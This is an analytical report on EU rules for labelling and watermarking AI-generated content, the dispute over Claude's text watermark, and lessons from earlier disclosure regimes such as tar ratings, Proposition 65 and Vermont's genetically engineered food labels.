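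If 30 of the 100 posts are AI-made, 9 of those carry a label, and 5 of the unlabelled ones are misleading, then misleading AI posts make up 5 of the 91 unlabelled posts, or 5.5%. If everyone who uses AI honestly complied, the other 25 AI posts would all be labelled, and misleading AI posts would make up 5 of the 75 unlabelled posts, or 6.7%. A missing label would then be much better evidence that a person made the post, but every unlabelled AI post would be misleading.

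### How the EU rule came into operation

The Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties in Article 50 began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts drafted the code, which has one section for providers and another for deployers. According to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026), providers who sign agree to meet quality requirements for their marks and detectors and to document what they do. No single marking technique meets all the requirements of Article 50, so providers must combine at least two, normally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Deployers who sign agree to follow rules on the design and placement of labels, and to deal with missing or incorrect ones.

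Deployers can use the EU icons as labels. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that a basic icon shows that AI was involved, while others distinguish content that AI generated entirely from content that it partly modified. In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it. The Commission does not seem to have tested whether the icons change what people believe.

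The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, and that final guidelines followed on 20 July, 13 days before the deadline. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but authorities will mainly check whether companies that sign follow it, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

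About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission listed 266 by 18 November, 103 of them for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ByteDance and Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, have signed neither section. Many of the deployers are advertising agencies, consultancies and small firms, and a few are large companies such as Lufthansa. The list gives some indication of who expects to need a label, but not of how much of their content carries one.

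The grace period for older AI systems to start marking their output ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that on the same day the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers chose a ban for a harm that a label would do little to reduce.

Detection is lagging in practice. In August, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled five of those detectors. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies. Until then, anyone checking a file may have to try several companies' detectors in turn.

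### How Claude's text watermark works

The American company Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would watermark the text they write. The dispute that followed illustrates the marking duty in practice, because critics raised a wide range of objections and Anthropic publicly answered many of them.

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and uses a random number to choose among them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". In watermarked text, a secret key and the few preceding words replace the random number. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches the result more often than chance would explain.

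Suppose a passage has 20 places where two words were equally likely, and the key selects one word at each. A passage written without Claude would match the key at about 10 of them, and at all 20 only about once in a million. Longer passages give more reliable results because they contain more of these choices. Real choices are seldom so evenly balanced, so a detector needs more of them. There are few in factual sentences, where often only one word is right, or in computer code, which would break if a term changed.

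Edits weaken the signal quickly because each word choice depends on the words before it. If the key uses the four preceding words, the check at a given place works only if all five words are still there. If a quarter of the words are replaced at random, all five survive at about 24% of places (0.75⁵). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports a similarly steep fall in OpenAI's results for its own text watermark. OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) when set to flag no more than about 1% of unmarked text. With a quarter of the words changed, it caught 17%.

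Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays of that length and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. If the text is unedited, the detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so ChatGPT wrote about 90% of the flagged essays. It also wrote 20 of the 911 unflagged essays, or about 2%. If the students changed a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so about a third of the flagged essays are not ChatGPT's. ChatGPT wrote 83 of the 974 unflagged essays, so a clean result lowers the chance that ChatGPT wrote an essay only from 10% to 8.5%.

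Correctly detecting the watermark shows only that Claude probably had some part in a text, not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. If no watermark is detected, the text may still be AI-generated, since another company's model may have written it with a different key or no watermark. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

*Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model that chooses a word for the sake of a watermark must sometimes choose a worse one. This is a fair criticism of the scheme the post describes, in which the model favours words on a secret "green" list. Anthropic says its method changes only the source of the randomness. If Claude would have chosen "grey" 60% of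 the time and "overcast" 40% of the time, those proportions stay the same across many sentences, but the watermark's key determines which sentence gets which word. Claude already chose words at random before it had a watermark, so a writer who wants the most precise word every time is objecting to random choice itself.

Anthropic also cites a test by Google DeepMind, which developed the technique. In about 20 million responses from Google's chatbot Gemini, thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02% between watermarked and ordinary text, and neither difference was statistically significant. Daring Fireball replies that nobody clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. That is probably true, and the ratings can only rule out a loss of quality large enough for ordinary users to notice. Human raters who compared answers side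 by side saw no difference, which is somewhat stronger evidence. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a co-chair of the group that drafted the code said quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens for this reason.

A second objection concerns people who use Claude only to polish their own writing. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude had tidied or translated it. Anthropic answered that proofreading changes few words and so may leave too little for a detector to find. But it confirmed that translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word in them. The Commission's final guidelines exempt translations from the marking duty, so Anthropic does more than the law requires. The law professor Edwards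 points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that exempt text may still be marked. She thinks that limiting marks to text written entirely by AI would make the duty almost useless.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region". Critics found this hard to believe of such a large company. OpenAI later took a regional approach, announcing in October that it would watermark ChatGPT text only in the EU and let developers elsewhere opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A regional watermark spares users outside Europe, but it misses text generated in New York and published in Paris.

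Anthropic has only partly addressed Daring Fireball's complaint about secrecy. In August nobody outside the company could check a text for the watermark. By December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations could apply for access to a detector, but ordinary users could not. Anyone can use a free tool to check files for Claude's signed metadata. Wider access to the detector would help people who face a false accusation, but it would also help forgers, who could keep editing a text until the detector no longer recognised it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, text watermarking is an early technology "with significant limitations", and OpenAI is also giving access to researchers first.

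### Costs observed and costs predicted

The backlash against Claude's watermark was loud but apparently small. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) repeats Business Insider's finding that dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled. Business Insider interviewed four of them. Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen overall, and Gizmodo noted that people regularly claim on X to be leaving AI companies. Some who cancelled admitted that they did not want clients or teachers to detect their use of AI. They object to the watermark because it might work, and a lawmaker has little reason to include that objection in *C*. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for years with much less protest, so some of the anger may have come from the announcement and its timing.

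People also began to evade the watermark almost at once. The developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes it. Daring Fireball recommended a web app called Declaude, which destroys the watermark by rewriting AI text in plainer prose. Edwards doubts that such tools put Anthropic in breach of Article 50, which requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. She expects ordinary users to leave the marks in place and unscrupulous ones to remove them.

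Stigma against honest AI users is still mostly a prediction. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* describes a researcher who uses Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English, and whose paper then carries the same watermark as a list of productivity tips written entirely by AI. CEPA raises the same concern and notes that only about one English speaker in five is a native speaker. The worry is reasonable, since experiments have found that disclosing AI use can lower trust. But readers cannot see a text watermark, and most clients and publishers cannot run the detector, so few honest users can have been stigmatized by it yet. Visible labels are a more immediate risk because anyone can react to them.

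Label fatigue, in which people stop noticing labels because they see so many, is also a prediction. Indicator found that many AI posts carried no label, which limits how many labels people see. Edwards raises the possibility that platforms will start to treat a watermark, or the lack of one, as evidence that content is unlawful or false. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from early 2026 that found no major platform filtering content by watermark.

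Unlike visible labels, hidden text marks should not falsely reassure readers about unmarked text, because readers do not know which texts are marked. The risk begins when a teacher or an editor runs a detector and takes a clean result as proof of human work. Under the assumptions about the 1,000 essays, students who edited ChatGPT's text to avoid detection are the most likely to benefit from that mistake.

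### What nobody has measured

Nobody has yet shown that labels or marks reduced deception anywhere they are in use. The audits count labels on posts, but they do not record whether viewers noticed a label, changed their minds or lost less money to fraud. They also do not measure compliance with Article 50. Indicator tested whether platforms recognised AI files and labelled them automatically, but the EU duty to label a deepfake falls on the business that uses the AI system. No published count shows what share of European companies' deepfakes have carried a label since August.

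Science Feedback could measure part of this by surveying the same platforms and countries again and comparing the share of misleading AI posts that carried labels before and after the rule. A rise would not prove that the rule caused it, because platforms have also been changing their own systems. YouTube, for example, introduced automatic labels in May 2026, according to Billo. Researchers would also need to know who saw the posts and what they did next. In January 2026 Science Feedback and its partners used the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, to request data on which accounts earn money from advertising, but they had received no reply when they published.

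Comparing countries would help separate the effect of the rule from other changes, but only if companies treat countries differently. Such a comparison is possible for ChatGPT, because OpenAI decided to mark its text only in the EU, but not for Claude, because Anthropic decided to mark its text everywhere. Researchers could compare, for instance, how often European and American universities wrongly accuse students of using AI, or miss those who did, before and after the change. Comparing fraud would be much harder, since criminals can work from any country and use a model without a watermark.

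## Results of earlier disclosure rules for cigarettes, chemicals and modified food

Older disclosure rules have had time to produce the evidence that AI labels still lack. Three American cases are useful because lawmakers and regulators started with very different amounts of proof. Scientists had already linked smoking to lung cancer when the federal government approved a way to tell smokers how much tar a cigarette yields. California made businesses warn people about listed chemicals unless they could show that the risk was insignificant. Vermont required labels on genetically engineered food although most scientists thought the food was safe. Researchers call such cases natural experiments because a policy change, rather than a scientist, determines who sees the disclosure. Other things change at the same time, so the disclosure's effect is harder to isolate than in a laboratory.

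### Tar and nicotine ratings

In the 1950s epidemiologists found that cigarette smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer, and other researchers produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar. Public health officials reasoned that cigarettes with less tar would cause less cancer. On 25 March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, told the major manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine yields if they used a standard machine test and made no health claims. In 1970 the companies agreed among themselves to print the yields in advertisements. The FTC (2008) later stressed that it had never required anyone to state them, so this was not strictly a disclosure rule, but the government had approved the measure, and advertisements used phrases such as "by FTC Method".

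A company that wanted to publish a cigarette rating had to keep records of the machine tests. Nobody had to prove that the rating predicted what a smoker would inhale, or that smokers who chose cigarettes with lower ratings would live longer.

The machine used to measure tar yields takes one two-second, 35-millilitre puff a minute and stops at a set butt length. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), tobacco industry researchers chose these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare the cigarettes of the day.

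Smokers do not puff the way the testing machine does. Most of them smoke for nicotine, and when a cigarette delivers less of it they take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who compensates for the missing nicotine also takes in more tar. Manufacturers designed cigarettes to allow this by cutting small ventilation holes in the paper around the filter, which the machine left open but a smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover.

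Suppose that air from the holes in a cigarette's filter makes up half of each puff. The testing machine then draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke and 17.5 of air, so the cigarette's rating is about half of what it would be without the holes. A smoker who covers the holes gets 35 millilitres of smoke, twice as much as the machine. If she also takes a puff that is 50% larger, she gets three times as much as the machine.

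The average rated tar yield of cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. But the tobacco in low-rated brands was not necessarily weaker. Several brands rated at 0.1 mg of nicotine had 8.7 to 11.2 mg in the tobacco, compared with an average of 10.2 mg for American brands. Among the Canadian brands in the same tests, Players Extra Light had the most nicotine in its tobacco (18.3 mg) and Players Full Flavour had the least (8.0 mg).

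The National Cancer Institute's review concluded that half a century of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. Some of its strongest evidence came from two American Cancer Society studies that began more than 20 years apart. Participants in the later study smoked cigarettes with much lower tar ratings, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers adjusted for the amount and duration of smoking.

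Other studies did find less lung cancer among people who smoked low-tar brands than among other smokers. The review gives two reasons to distrust them. People who switch to low-tar brands care more about their health and may also be more likely to cut down or quit. Many of the studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching makes someone smoke 25 a day instead of 20, comparing them with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes hides the harm from the extra five.

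### How the ratings reassured smokers

*Public Understanding of Risk and Reasons for Smoking Low-Yield Products* (Weinstein, 2001) cites a survey in which only 3% of smokers could state the tar in their cigarettes to within 2 mg. Only about 6% of the cigarettes sold had the figure on the pack. Smokers relied on words such as "light" and "ultra light", which the FTC had never defined and manufacturers based on machine-measured yields. About 40% of people who smoked light cigarettes and 60% of those who smoked ultra lights said they did so to reduce the risks of smoking without having to quit.

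This false reassurance was especially harmful because quitting would have reduced the risk and switching did not. It is harder to say how many people kept smoking because of it. In a 1995 Canadian survey, 16.7% of smokers who had switched from regular to light cigarettes had recently tried to quit, compared with 15.1% of those who had stayed with regular ones. Among American Air Force trainees who had to abstain during basic training, 12.5% of those who had earlier switched brands for their health were still abstinent a year later, compared with 11.1% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Weinstein argues that switching probably weakened smokers' motivation to quit, because switchers were more worried about their health and more interested in quitting but did not quit more often.

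That inference is plausible but far from certain. Some people may have switched to low-yield brands because they had already tried to quit and failed, and the surveys could not separate them from the rest. Weinstein cites a 1986 survey in which people who had smoked low-yield brands were less likely to have quit than other smokers. But many early quitters would have stopped before such brands were common, so the comparison makes the brands look worse than it should. The evidence that smokers felt reassured is much stronger than the evidence on how many died as a result.

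The cigarette ratings did not meet the threshold. The harm from smoking was certain (*p* was 1) and its size (*H*) was enormous, but the ratings prevented almost none of it and probably added to it. Proof that smoking kills therefore could not justify them.

### Withdrawing the ratings

By 2001 health authorities had spent decades recommending low-tar cigarettes to smokers who could not quit. Because bad advice to smokers has serious consequences, the National Cancer Institute still required those who claimed these cigarettes were safer to prove it, rather than letting the advice stand until scientists proved it wrong. It found that the evidence did not support the claim.

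The FTC took seven more years to act. It had asked for a scientific conference on the test in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing test, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. When the FTC proposed withdrawing its guidance in 2008, it received 36 comments, of which 27 supported the proposal and seven opposed it. The opponents included all four major American manufacturers, which argued that dropping a measure after 40 years would confuse consumers, and that without a single standard companies might compete by choosing whichever test gave their brands the best results. Three of them suggested extra disclosures instead, and one proposed the wording "results may vary".

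The FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to withdraw the guidance. In its announcement, the agency called the ratings "confusing at best". Its own consumer alert had warned smokers not to trust the numbers, but advertisements implied that the FTC endorsed them. Companies could still print yields if the claims were not misleading. The notice did not ban the word "light", because that question was already before a court.

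The companies had known about the problem much earlier. In a 1961 memo, a tobacco company recognised that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake, and in a 1975 test, the maker of Marlboro found that smokers got as much tar and nicotine from the light version as from the regular one. One FTC commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, noted that the industry had never given the agency its decades of such research. The argument that firms often hold the evidence lawmakers need therefore applies to the effects of disclosures as well as the harms of products.

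### Proposition 65 and the reversed burden

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. A business does not have to warn if the exposure is too low to pose a significant risk, but the business must show this.

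Once the state has listed a chemical, a business that exposes people to it has the burden of proving that the dose is too low to matter, and loses if the court can't decide. Uncertainty about the dose therefore leads to a warning, which it wouldn't under an ordinary rule. The state still needs grounds to believe that a chemical can cause cancer before listing it, but a chemical that does so at high doses may be almost harmless in the amounts found in a floor cleaner.

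The main reason to put the burden of proof on manufacturers is that they know what is in their products and can measure it more cheaply than their customers can. If missing evidence always counted in a company's favour, the company would have little reason to look for any, as the tobacco industry's silence suggests.

Much of the benefit seems to come from companies changing their products to avoid having to print warnings. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* describes a study in which researchers interviewed manufacturers. Of these, 81% said they consulted the law's list of chemicals when formulating products or buying raw materials, and 63% said the law also led them to reformulate products that they sold outside California. Ohayon, one of the researchers, says companies are very reluctant to sell a product with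 a label about cancer. EHN's *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals* reports that nearly 80% of surveyed companies had reformulated to avoid a warning.

Companies may credit the law with changes they would have made anyway, and those with the best records may be the most willing to be interviewed. Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies do not depend on companies' own accounts. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, by Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, used such measurements from a national health survey. According to Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*, exposures fell across the country after California listed the chemicals. That fits the claim that companies changed their recipes nationwide, but there are other possible explanations, such as federal rules or bad publicity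 about the same chemicals. Schwarzman has called for chemicals policies that require before-and-after testing, which would make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Payments from Proposition 65 enforcement cases helped fund the study of body measurements, and two of its five researchers had earlier written a law review article on the law's benefits. An independent replication would be very valuable, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the findings. EHN adds that the law doesn't stop a company from replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that is just as harmful.

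### Too many warnings

In *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, Polsky and Schwarzman (2020) defend Proposition 65 but do not deny that its warnings are everywhere. Their abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Article finds benefits from California law requiring disclosure of chemicals causing cancer*, begins with the joke that newcomers to California might think they had entered dangerous territory, since shelves and public garages carry the warning.

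The reversed burden of proof makes unnecessary warnings likely. A garage owner who is unsure whether exhaust fumes exceed the safe level can pay for measurements, risk a lawsuit or put up a sign. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $50,000, her expected loss is $1,000, far more than the price of a sign. She therefore puts up the sign whether or not the fumes are dangerous.

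Suppose that 100 garages are in this position and that 10 of them have a significant level of fumes. If only those 10 put up a sign, every sign marks a real risk. If 70 of the other 90 also put one up, only 10 of the 80 signs do. Every driver who needs a warning then gets one, but drivers have little reason to pay attention to the signs. These figures are invented, and the large number of signs actually posted in California does not prove that people there ignore them. But it suggests that the law works more through what companies do to avoid a warning than through what customers do after reading one.

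### The glyphosate warning

The courts have limited how far California can take this approach. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" to humans. DTN's *Court Blocks Calif. Glyphosate Warning* (2023) notes that most of the scientific community disagrees. California still required a cancer warning. Wheat and corn growers, the manufacturer Monsanto and other businesses sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to say something they believed was false.

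In November 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for the businesses in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*. Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023) reports that the court voted 2–1 to uphold a permanent ban on enforcing the state's warning for glyphosate. The judges accepted that California has an interest in protecting its citizens' health. But they held that a warning of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" does not directly advance that interest, in a passage quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*. The court also found that the state had less burdensome ways to spread its message, according to *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the warning.

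The reversed burden of proof therefore did not hold for glyphosate. Because the state had too little support for its claim that glyphosate was dangerous, a business challenging the warning did not have to prove that its product was safe at the usual dose. The judgment did not strike down Proposition 65 as a whole, and warnings about chemicals whose danger is well established are easier to defend.

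### Labels on genetically engineered food

The claim of harm was weakest for genetically engineered food. Most scientists thought it safe to eat, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed mandatory labels. Supporters of labels relied largely on the public's wish to know, as did supporters of labels for hormone-treated milk or a product's country of origin. Legislators in 25 American states introduced 70 labelling bills in 2016, but only Vermont's law, passed in 2014, took effect. From 1 July 2016 it required food companies there to print a plain notice such as "produced with genetic engineering". A federal law replaced it before the end of that month, but the labels stayed on packaged food for months afterwards.

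Since nobody had to show that modified food was harmful, the argument was mostly about how the label would affect shoppers. Opponents predicted that shoppers would read it as a warning and become more afraid of safe food. Supporters replied that people fear a risk less when they feel in control of it. Earlier studies, which tested hypothetical labels, had supported both sides.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used the Vermont law to test these predictions on real labels. They combined telephone surveys of Vermonters with online surveys of people in other states from the same five periods, totalling 7,871 responses. Both surveys used a five-point scale, but a 5 in Vermont meant strong opposition to genetically modified ingredients in the food supply, while a 5 elsewhere meant being very concerned that such food was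 a health hazard.

| Survey | Vermont, average opposition | Other states, average concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labelling began | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Because the surveys in Vermont and in other states used different questions, Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the changes in the two averages rather than the averages themselves, a method called difference-in-differences. Average opposition to genetically modified food in Vermont fell from 3.85 in the three surveys before labelling to 3.62 in the two after it, a drop of 0.24. The average for other states rose by 0.04. If opposition in Vermont would otherwise have changed as it did in other states, labelling lowered it by 0.28 points. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for age, education, income and political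 affiliation.

The study's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a different version of the model, which lets Vermont and the other states follow separate trends and gives a drop of 0.594 points. Opposition in Vermont was rising before labelling, so this version probably projects a further rise and counts the lack of one as an effect of the label. Kolodinsky and Lusk got 19% by dividing 0.594 by 3.077, the model's figure for Vermont after the drop. Dividing by the level before the drop (3.077 + 0.594, or 3.671) gives 16%. Neither percentage means much, because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0.

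The result also depends heavily on the survey of March 2016, four months before the law took effect, when opposition in Vermont was unusually high. Without that survey, the simple estimate falls from 0.28 to about 0.15. Vermont's average barely changed between March 2014 and March 2017, from 3.74 to 3.72, and the average elsewhere stayed the same. The coming law may have caused the spike and the labels may then have reduced it, but the spike could equally have been due to chance or to news unrelated to labels.

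Vermont is a single state, so something else that happened there in 2016 could also explain the change in attitudes. Kolodinsky and Lusk checked some alternatives. The legislature passed the law without a ballot, so there had been no campaign to sway voters, and Vermonters were no more likely to have come across information about genetic engineering after labelling than before. Leaving out nearby states, where shoppers might also have seen the labels, made little difference. But the surveys measured attitudes, not purchases, and could not show why attitudes changed. Lusk, who had worried that shoppers would read the label as a warning, suggests in Wallheimer's report for Purdue University that shoppers who saw it on brands they trusted decided the ingredients must be fine.

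The evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that a plain label must frighten people, but much weaker as proof that labels reassure them. Even if real, a drop of 0.15 to 0.28 on a five-point scale would be modest.

### When disclosure changes the advice

The cases so far mainly concerned how people react to a disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects the person who discloses it. A doctor has such a conflict when she recommends a drug whose manufacturer pays her. Cain gives the details in a doctoral dissertation.

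The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw only from about three feet away for about ten seconds, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine each jar closely, and gave each estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with a conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

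| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure made conflicted advisers raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less and discounted it by about $2.50 more, but that was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were worse than those of estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. The difference in error was statistically significant, while the differences in pay were borderline significant.

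Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser who has given fair warning may also feel less guilty about misleading someone, an effect they call moral licensing.

The jars of coins were a flawed test because students tended to undervalue the coins even when they had no reason to lie. Inflated advice could therefore bring a guess closer to the truth by accident, which may be why an undisclosed conflict of interest did not make guesses less accurate. The researchers repeated the experiment with house prices, which students could judge better, and gave each estimator the same adviser for four rounds. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they learned of the conflict.

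Loewenstein and colleagues also found that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice. In another experiment, advisers who stood to gain recommended the worse of two prize draws. The share of people who followed this advice rose from 52% without disclosure to 81% with it, although people said they trusted the advice less after disclosure. They did not want to seem unwilling to help or to imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the information came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

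Other researchers found that disclosure helps when advisers can build a reputation or when listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that an adviser's lies were obvious in those experiments because the suggestions lay outside the range of possible values. A real doctor can usually believe, or claim to believe, that a drug is right for the patient. The objection is reasonable, though Cain was defending his own earlier work, and it implies that disclosure works better where lies are easy to detect.

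### Where the comparisons with AI labels hold

Tar ratings are the clearest example of how a disclosure can fail even when the harm is beyond dispute. A low tar number reassured smokers about the cigarettes that carried it, whereas an AI label makes people more cautious about labelled content and may reassure them about unlabelled content. The closest counterpart to a low tar number is a mark or test used to vouch for content, such as signed metadata recording that a photograph came from a camera, or a detector that finds no watermark. A forger can edit an AI-generated text until the detector finds nothing, much as cigarette engineers used ventilation holes to lower the measured tar without reducing what smokers inhaled.

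If viewers misunderstand the EU's icon, campaigns to correct them will have to compete with a symbol the Commission designed, much as the FTC had to compete with its own name in cigarette advertisements. Misunderstandings of the icon may be harder to discover. Lung cancer deaths eventually gave scientists a way to check whether low-tar cigarettes were safer, and the FTC still took 42 years to withdraw its guidance. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people deceived by unlabelled fakes. It would therefore be sensible to follow the National Cancer Institute and keep the burden of proof on those who claim that a label works, even after it has become law.

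Proposition 65 suggests that labels can benefit people who never read them, because manufacturers changed their recipes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on health and safety warnings that also found more benefit from changes by those who had to disclose than from changes by the public. An advertising agency that dislikes the words "AI-generated" may similarly hire a real actor. But while removing a dangerous chemical makes a product safer unless the substitute is as bad, replacing AI with an actor does not make an advertisement less deceptive if the actor makes the same false claim. If the AI version was harmless, the agency has spent more money and protected nobody. Fraudsters would not label their fakes anyway, so they have no reason to change anything.

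Warning signs in Californian garages became less useful because there were too many of them. Platforms and users currently label so little AI content that people can't rely on a missing label. Reversing the burden of proof could lead to too many labels here as well, since a publisher unsure whether its editing software counts as AI would label everything to be safe. It would also be unfair to people who cannot prove that they did not use AI. A manufacturer can measure the lead in a cup, but a photographer without signed metadata may have no way to prove that a picture is real. The reversal makes more sense for AI providers, who know what their systems produce and hold the keys to their watermarks.

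The glyphosate ruling is a weak precedent against labels that disclose how content was made. Scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer, but a company normally knows whether it used AI to make a video. A harm label such as "this video may mislead viewers" is more like California's glyphosate warning, because the company could sincerely disagree with it.

Labels on engineered food resemble AI labels more closely than the other cases. Both disclose how a product was made, even when it is harmless, and in both debates critics feared that people would read a plain notice as a warning. Vermont's experience gives some hope that the stigma fades once people see the label on brands they know. But shoppers did not need to tell safe engineered food from dangerous engineered food, because as far as scientists could tell all of it was safe. AI images can illustrate true or false claims,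 so viewers who grow comfortable with the label may become easier to deceive. The absence of a label is also more informative in a shop, because the law binds identifiable food companies, while many makers of deepfakes are anonymous or exempt.

The coin-jar experiment is most relevant to political advertising. A campaign that must label a fabricated speech "AI-generated" may feel entitled to fabricate more because it has warned the audience. If so, labels would make the content itself worse, and *e* would be smaller than it appears in experiments that show everyone the same fake. The comparison is weaker in other ways. The coin-jar note disclosed a motive, which voters can already guess when they see a campaign ad, while an AI label discloses a method. Viewers also do not feel obliged to spare a candidate's feelings, as a patient might with a doctor. Researchers could test for moral licensing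 by asking campaign staff to write scripts for AI ads, telling half of them that the ad will carry a label, and comparing how far each group strays from what the opponent really said.

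## What courts and lawmakers have accepted as proof

Lawmakers can pass a labelling rule on whatever evidence satisfies them, but in the United States anyone who has to add the label can ask a court to examine that evidence. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, so judges treat a required label as compelled speech and usually make the government justify it. How much the government must prove depends mainly on whether the label applies to advertising or to political speech.

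### Four American tests

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1985. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, telling them that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Court sided with Ohio on this point. A state may require a business to add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a state interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio had not surveyed readers to find out whether they confused fees with costs, but the Court thought the possibility of deception so obvious that no survey was necessary.

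But a state cannot call every risk obvious. Silvia Ibanez, a Florida lawyer who was also an accountant and a certified financial planner, listed both qualifications on her business cards. Florida's accountancy board reprimanded her for misleading the public, although the qualifications were genuine and the board could not point to anyone who had misunderstood them. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled for Ibanez because the board had shown no harm that was "potentially real, not purely hypothetical".

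In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered a California law that required unlicensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to announce that the state had not licensed them as medical facilities. The statement was true, but California had no evidence that women visiting the centres thought they were licensed, so the Court considered the harm hypothetical. The notice was also a heavy burden, because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

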